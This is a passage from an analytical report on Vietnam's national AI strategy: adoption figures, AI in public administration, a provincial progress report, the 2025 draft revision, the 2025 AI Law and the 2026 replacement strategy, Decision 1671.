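| Indonesia | 11.7% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

By early 2026, Vietnam ranked 35th in the world for the share of people using AI, and that share had grown faster than in any other low- or middle-income economy. If "application" in the ranking target means how many people use AI, this is Vietnam's best result, placing it clearly second in ASEAN.

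Other estimates are much higher. In a survey by Google, the investment company Temasek and the consultancy Bain, 81% of Vietnamese internet users said they engaged with AI every day. Dang attributes the gap to such surveys counting AI features built into familiar apps. The share of companies applying AI in management more than doubled in two years to 72% in 2024, according to MISA, which sells business software and so has a commercial interest in companies feeling that they are behind. That figure could cover anything from a redesigned production process to an accountant using a chatbot.

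The government probably contributed little to this. Its strategy came out almost two years before ChatGPT, and people can start using a foreign chatbot without a ministry's help. The government had far more control over how its own offices used AI.

### AI in public administration

Decision 127 promised faster and cheaper public services but gave no figures. The main outside assessment of AI in government, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025), studied readiness and obstacles rather than results, so it doesn't show whether services became faster or cheaper. UNDP and the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, a Vietnamese think tank, presented the assessment in Hanoi on 18 March 2025 and released the full report the next month.

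The team conducted more than 30 interviews with central and local officials, companies and AI experts, and drew on official reports, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam’s ministry revamps AI strategy to enhance public sector efficiency*. Such interviews are good for finding out what hinders officials, but they can't show what share of agencies use AI or how much time it saves.

The team's clearest example of success was the Supreme People's Court's virtual assistant for judges, which finds past verdicts and summarises documents. It dates from 2022 and uses older AI methods than ChatGPT's. Nguyen Duc Lam, one of the researchers, said that it cut judges' workload by up to 30% and that preparing a simple judgment for publication online now took minutes instead of a day. The 30% is a maximum, so the typical saving is unknown, but the task is specific and the gain is plausible. Elsewhere, agencies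 were using facial recognition for public security and AI to monitor traffic, and Tay Ninh province had added AI to its surveillance cameras and to its handling of citizens' feedback.

UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) identified general obstacles across government. Agencies held large amounts of data but rarely shared it, and they had few AI experts of their own and relied heavily on private companies. Rules on data and ethics were incomplete, and money was short. Do Thanh Huyen, a UNDP policy analyst, added that leaders did not understand AI well enough and so invested too little in staff and infrastructure. UNDP also found that agencies paid too little attention to the risks, a more serious problem for facial recognition than for a tool that summarises court documents.

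The assessment has five recommendations:

1. Invest in data, computing and staff training in government agencies.
2. Write clear rules on accountability, ethics, risk and privacy.
3. Work with companies and research institutes on AI products for the public sector.
4. Open up government data and connect agencies' systems.
5. Monitor AI systems and assess their impact, with attention to transparency, fairness and privacy.

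Decision 127 had already ordered ministries to do much of this in 2021, including opening up government data and writing liability rules. Outside experts were still recommending these basic steps four years later, which suggests slow progress on the parts of the strategy that needed several ministries to cooperate.

These findings also suggest that Vietnam's 73.21 for Public Sector Adoption may not reflect wide use of AI. Iida and colleagues include online service delivery in that pillar, so a government with good websites and few AI systems can still score well.

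### One province's account

On 19 November 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for reports on how the strategy had gone up to 2025. In Quang Ngai, a province in central Vietnam, the provincial chairman passed on the request within two days, the science department wrote to other offices on 24 November, and a deputy director signed the finished report on 12 December. Sở Khoa học và Công nghệ Quảng Ngãi's *Kết quả thực hiện Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025) is an example of the material the ministry had to work with. It compiles what each office reported about itself, mostly for 2025 alone.

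The province was quick to issue its own plan for the strategy, on 4 June 2021, just over four months after Decision 127. Its departments then drew up detailed plans to 2025 and 2030.

Several of the results do involve AI. At the launch of a digital literacy campaign on 28 July 2025, the province trained 8,000 officials and other state employees to use it, though a session for that many people can't have gone very deep. The province also told its departments to issue principles for using chatbots at work, and it was adding AI to its online public services. In forests with a high risk of fire, it installed AI cameras connected to a monitoring centre. This is probably the best example in the report, because the cameras have a clear purpose and people can't watch a whole forest all the time. The department does not report how many fires the cameras detected.

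Bank branches in the province used AI for customer service, identity checks, fraud detection and credit scoring. Banks would very likely have done this without a provincial plan.

A large part of the report is about digitisation in general. It covers:

- electronic medical records at all 36 of the province's health facilities
- digital records of 269 historical sites
- QR codes at 15 points around the Son My memorial, which commemorates the My Lai massacre
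- 26 automatic stations that monitor wastewater and emissions
- an online marketplace for local products
- drones that spray crops

None of these is itself an application of AI, though some could supply data for AI later, and a province may sensibly put its medical records in order before it buys software to analyse them. If other provinces answered the same way, a national total of "AI results" would include a good deal of ordinary computing. Quang Ngai may not be typical, and Hanoi or Ho Chi Minh City would have much more to report.

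The department reported that the province had not attracted a single project, domestic or foreign, to develop or apply AI and data science. Most of the province's companies were small or very small and had little money, so the department expected them to need time to adopt AI in production. It asked the ministry to help them join national technology programmes, and asked other ministries to seek AI investment for the province and pay for basic IT infrastructure.

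## How did Chinh's government try to revise the strategy, and what replaced it?

Chinh's government drafted a revision of the 2021 strategy in May 2025 and promised to issue it by the end of that year, but had not done so when he left office in April 2026. It did complete a law on AI, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025. The next government, under Prime Minister Le Minh Hung, issued a new strategy on 28 August 2026.

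### What prompted the revision

Decision 127 did not provide for ChatGPT and similar tools, which most people had in mind when they talked about AI in 2025. The May 2025 draft includes tasks on a Vietnamese large language model, virtual assistants for officials and tools for checking content from AI products.

The political push to revise the strategy came from the Politburo's Resolution 57 of 22 December 2024, on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. One of its goals was to put Vietnam in Southeast Asia's top three for AI research and development by 2030, so Decision 127's target of fourth was too low. The government adopted an action programme for the resolution on 9 January 2025 and amended it on 1 April.

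After the ministry merger of February 2025, the new science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, was responsible for both AI research and much of digital government. Decision 127 had split these responsibilities between two ministries.

On 13 March Chinh set up a government steering committee with himself as chairman. It replaced three bodies that had dealt with digital transformation, administrative reform and Project 06 (a programme for population data and electronic identity). According to the science ministry's monthly report, *Chuyển đổi số quốc gia tháng 3 năm 2025* (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ, 2025), 56 of 63 provinces and 16 of 22 ministries and central agencies had issued plans for carrying out the action programme by 26 March. None of the programme's 12 tasks on skilled workers had produced a concrete result.

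### What Chinh said and ordered

Chinh's reported remarks at the committee were mostly about science and technology in general. On 20 July 2025 he asked for "clear responsibilities, timelines, and measurable outcomes", in the words of VietnamPlus' *PM urges acceleration of sci-tech development, digital transformation*. Officials had completed 76 of the action plan's 106 tasks in the first half of the year, and the government had arranged about 25 trillion dong (roughly $950 million) for science, innovation and digital transformation. VietnamPlus reported no order from Chinh on AI or the strategy.

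AI was more prominent at the committee's fourth meeting, on 24 September. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, the government had chosen an AI platform as one of three strategic products, alongside 5G networks and blockchain. Chinh told every ministry and province to complete its databases by the end of 2025. This was useful for AI because the science ministry had listed scattered data as a weakness five years earlier. The government also planned to send the National Assembly eight bills related to science and technology.

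By then, Chinh had issued a list of strategic technologies with AI among the priorities. CAND's *Vietnam racing in AI development* paraphrases him as telling a committee meeting on 28 March that such technologies "must tackle Vietnam's practical challenges". The meeting was probably in 2026, which would be ten days before he left office. VietnamPlus' *PM approves national data strategy to drive digital government* reports that on another occasion he named institutions, infrastructure and human resources as three "strategic digital breakthroughs". These remarks are too general to show what he wanted from a new AI strategy. His science minister made a more detailed public case for one.

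### The May 2025 draft

The draft decision, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), has Chinh's name in the signature block but no signature, number or full date. Its main goal for 2030 was for Vietnam to rank in ASEAN's top three and the world's top 50 for "AI readiness in government".

This wording made the ranking target easier to check, because it closely matches the name of the Oxford Insights index. It also narrowed the target, since a country can score well on government readiness with little AI research of its own.

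The computing target improved on Decision 127 by specifying both capacity and access. The state would build three high-performance computing centres with at least 20,000 GPUs in total, and would offer the capacity at reasonable prices to researchers, start-ups, smaller companies and public agencies. The GPU target was ambitious, since Nvidia's estimate for the whole country in August 2026 was only 10,000 to 15,000. But the draft gives no cost or sites for the centres and, unlike Decision 127, doesn't assign them to particular ministries.

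The draft added numerical targets for talent: 1,000 leading experts and more than 50,000 specialists and engineers. Decision 127 had called for any one institution to enter ASEAN's top 20 for AI research and training, but the draft named three that should do so: the national universities in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, and Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

The draft still had no total budget, but it reserved shares of three state funds for AI:

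- about 5% of the National Foundation for Science and Technology Development, for research
- about 20% of the National Technology Innovation Fund, for companies adopting AI
- about 30% of a high-technology venture capital fund, for start-ups

A fixed share gives AI some protection from competing claims, but the amount of money depends on the size of each fund, which the draft does not state.

Decision 127, issued in 2021, called for three national AI innovation centres, 50 open datasets and more papers and patents by 2030. The draft omits these targets and replaces the one for datasets with a requirement that every ministry and province publish good-quality open data. It also does not assess the 2025 targets, which were then seven months from their deadline. Because the draft would have amended Decision 127 without expressly repealing it, the legal status of the omitted targets is unclear.

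Many of the new targets were for 100% of something. A few of these are easy enough to check, such as using AI in all fully online public services. Others would have been very hard to measure:

- AI monitoring the health of 100% of the population
- 100% of AI applications being effective and solving real problems
- AI skills for 100% of the workforce
- one million companies using AI in production or business to raise productivity
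- a contribution from AI to a 30% rise in labour productivity

The health target could mean anything from a phone app to continuous medical monitoring, and the company target doesn't define "use". The productivity target has no baseline year and no method for separating AI's contribution from that of other factors. Requiring every AI application to be effective can't work as a real target, because some experiments have to fail.

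The draft also shows signs of haste. Its targets required all cities to manage their infrastructure with digital twins (computer models that track a physical system), but its task list specified six cities. Ministries and provinces had to issue their own AI plans by 30 July 2025, about two months after the draft began to circulate.

Under one proposed change, the science ministry would have written a framework for assessing the AI readiness of ministries, provinces and the country, and published the findings every year. The ministry would still have been assessing its own work, but publishing the findings this time would have helped outsiders judge the results.

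### The missed deadline

Science minister Hung said at a conference in Hanoi on 15 September 2025 that Vietnam would update the 2021 strategy and issue an AI law by the end of the year, according to VGP's *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025). He described AI as the country's future "intellectual infrastructure", comparable to electricity, and promised a national AI supercomputing centre and a digital assistant for every citizen. VietNamNet reported that the National Technology Innovation Fund would spend at least 40% of its budget on AI adoption. This was twice the share in the May draft.

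The ministry did not seem close to issuing a new strategy. In November, six months after circulating the revision, it was still asking provinces how the 2021 strategy had gone. Quảng Ngãi's Department of Science and Technology replied with a report that listed the province's 2021 plan as the basis for its next tasks and did not mention a new strategy.

Hung repeated the promise on 5 December in an article, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (Nguyen, 2025), this time giving the fund's share as "at least 30-40%". The National Assembly passed the law five days later, but the strategy had still not appeared by the end of the year.

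On 28 February 2026 Chinh's government issued Decision 367, its plan for carrying out the AI Law. The decision set a new deadline of 2026 for the strategy and required a review at least every three years, according to LuatVietnam's *In 2026, the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. LuatVietnam's summary contains no reason for the delay. In his December article Hung called AI "a rapidly changing field", which explains why the strategy needed updating but not why the update was late.

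The law may be part of the reason. The same ministry was preparing both documents, and it would have made sense to settle the legal rules before writing a strategy based on them. The Party also held its five-yearly congress in January 2026, with a change of government to follow, so officials had reason to leave a plan to 2030 to the people who would carry it out.

### The AI Law

The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026, the day after Decision 367, and filled much of the legal gap that Decision 127 had left to several ministries. For example, the Ministry of Justice was supposed to write rules on liability, which is difficult until the law separates the parties involved. According to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026), a developer builds or trains a system, a provider puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. The law also defines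 users and "affected persons", who may be harmed by a system they never chose to use.

The law also defines a "serious incident" as an event in which an AI system causes or is likely to cause significant damage to life, health, rights, property or public order, among other things. It requires that humans stay able to control and intervene in all decisions of AI systems.

AI used exclusively for defence, security or cryptography is exempt. The exemption is large, because Vietnamese agencies already use facial recognition for public security. How much it covers will depend on how officials interpret "exclusively", since a street camera can be used for both traffic management and policing.

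The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, according to a headline in a Party news digest, *Điểm tin KHCN, ĐMST & CĐS số 43* (2026). The list of high-risk systems came only after Chinh's term, when Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed Decision 33/2026. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) reported the decision on 2 July, so companies had no official list to check their products against for the law's first four months.

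Several bodies enforce the law. Under Decision 367, the Ministry of Science and Technology runs a national AI portal and a database of AI systems, the Ministry of Public Security handles data security, and other ministries write safety requirements for their own fields. The Ministry of Justice and the Government Office take part in inspections. The portal and database opened on 28 August 2026.

Decision 367 also ordered the science ministry to set up a national AI development fund in 2026–2027. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reported the order but did not give the fund's size. The fund still needed its own decree. Chinh's government completed the law and a plan to carry it out, but left its successor to create the fund, list the high-risk systems and write the strategy.

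### The replacement

Le Minh Hung's government issued two related plans before the strategy itself. On 14 July 2026 it approved a wider digital strategy, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Phê duyệt Chiến lược quốc gia về chuyển đổi số* (2026). The AI Law is one of that strategy's legal bases. On 11 August it approved the AI workforce programme that Decision 367 had ordered.

Three days later, Tran Anh Tu, a science ministry official, said the ministry was submitting the strategy to the prime minister and that other ministries largely agreed on its technical content, according to VietNamNet. The main targets he listed were the same as in the final version.

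Deputy Prime Minister Dung signed Decision 1671 on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026). Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) credits the approval to the prime minister. The two accounts can both be correct, since a deputy had also signed Decision 127 on a prime minister's behalf.

Vietstock's *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026) has the fullest published list of targets. The table compares them with those in the earlier plans.

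| Aim for 2030 | Decision 127 (2021) | May 2025 draft | Decision 1671 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in Southeast Asia | Top 4 for AI research, development and application | Top 3 for government AI readiness | Top 3 for AI research and development |
| World rank | Top 50 | Top 50 | None announced |
| Vietnamese AI brands | 10 | 10 | At least 10 |
| Vietnamese-language models | No number | No number | At least 8 |
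| Computing | 3 national centres | 3 state centres with at least 20,000 GPUs | About 560 exaflops, using about 500 megawatts |
| Workforce | No number | 1,000 leading experts, over 50,000 specialists and engineers | 10,000 highly qualified professionals, 50,000 graduates able to apply AI |
| Online public services | Less waiting, lower cost | AI in all fully online services | AI in all online services |
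| Companies | No number | 1 million using AI | 60% of those using AI report gains |
| Economy | No number | Contribution to 30% higher productivity | AI economy about 6% of GDP, exports about $5 billion, productivity up 10–15% where firms use AI |
| Money | No amount | Shares of three state funds | AI investment of 1–1.5% of GDP a year |

The brand target carries over most clearly, but the brands must now be able to compete in regional and international markets, according to VGP. That is a somewhat better test than a "reputation", though someone still has to judge whether a brand meets it.

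The ranking target now uses the wording of Resolution 57. It is closer to the 2021 strategy's aim than the May draft was, but VGP's summary again doesn't specify an index, and Vietnam already ranks third in AI patents per inhabitant.

The computing target of 560 exaflops is far larger than anything in the earlier plans. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, measured here in BF16, a number format common in AI training. By Nvidia's specifications, reaching the target would take more than half a million H100 GPUs, or about 250,000 of the newer B200s. The power requirement also exceeds the 373 megawatts that all of Vietnam's existing data centres can draw. The target appears to cover companies' facilities as well as the state's, but Vietnam would still need at least 16 times as many GPUs as Nvidia counted in August 2026, and most of the GPUs needed would have to be much faster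 than an H100.

Investment would have to grow just as steeply. The target for AI, 1% to 1.5% of GDP, is roughly three times what Vietnam spends on all research and development, though AI investment also includes buildings and equipment. The state is to "ensure funding" through orders, assigned tasks and bidding, while tax incentives and cheaper loans are still to be studied.

The new workforce target is less demanding than it looks. The May draft called for more than 50,000 AI specialists and engineers. In Decision 1671, the 50,000 are graduates who can use AI in their work, and only a separate 10,000 are highly qualified. According to Viet Nam News' *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026), the workforce programme calls for at least 1,500 of the 10,000 to be able to develop core technologies and lead important projects, and for at least ten advanced AI training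 and research centres by 2030. The target for centres resembles Decision 127's target of ten key institutions by 2025.

The two plans' targets don't quite match. The programme aims to give AI skills to at least 90% of civil servants and other public employees by 2030, but under the strategy 100% of them should be using AI at work every week.

The target for companies can be read in two ways. Viet Nam News reported that 60% of enterprises should apply AI to improve efficiency. Vietstock and Ha Chi (2026), in *Vietnam targets AI economy to reach 6% of GDP by 2030*, reported that 60% of businesses already using AI should improve their results, which matches Tu's description. On the second reading, Vietnam could meet the target with very few companies using AI, as long as 60% of them improved their results.

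Decision 1671 is better organised than Decision 127. Nguyen Khac Lich, who heads the science ministry's AI department, said its targets fall into four levels: inputs, outputs, results and wider impact. The new strategy has 32 targets and 97 tasks, each with a responsible body, an expected output and a schedule. Heads of ministries and provinces answer to the prime minister for their results. Projects under way from the 2021 strategy will either continue to completion or become part of the new one.

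An expected output can still be vague. For example, the State Bank must lead a task called "AI for banking" from 2026 to 2030, and the expected output is AI models, products and services in banking, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á*. Bank branches in Quang Ngai were already using such products in 2025.
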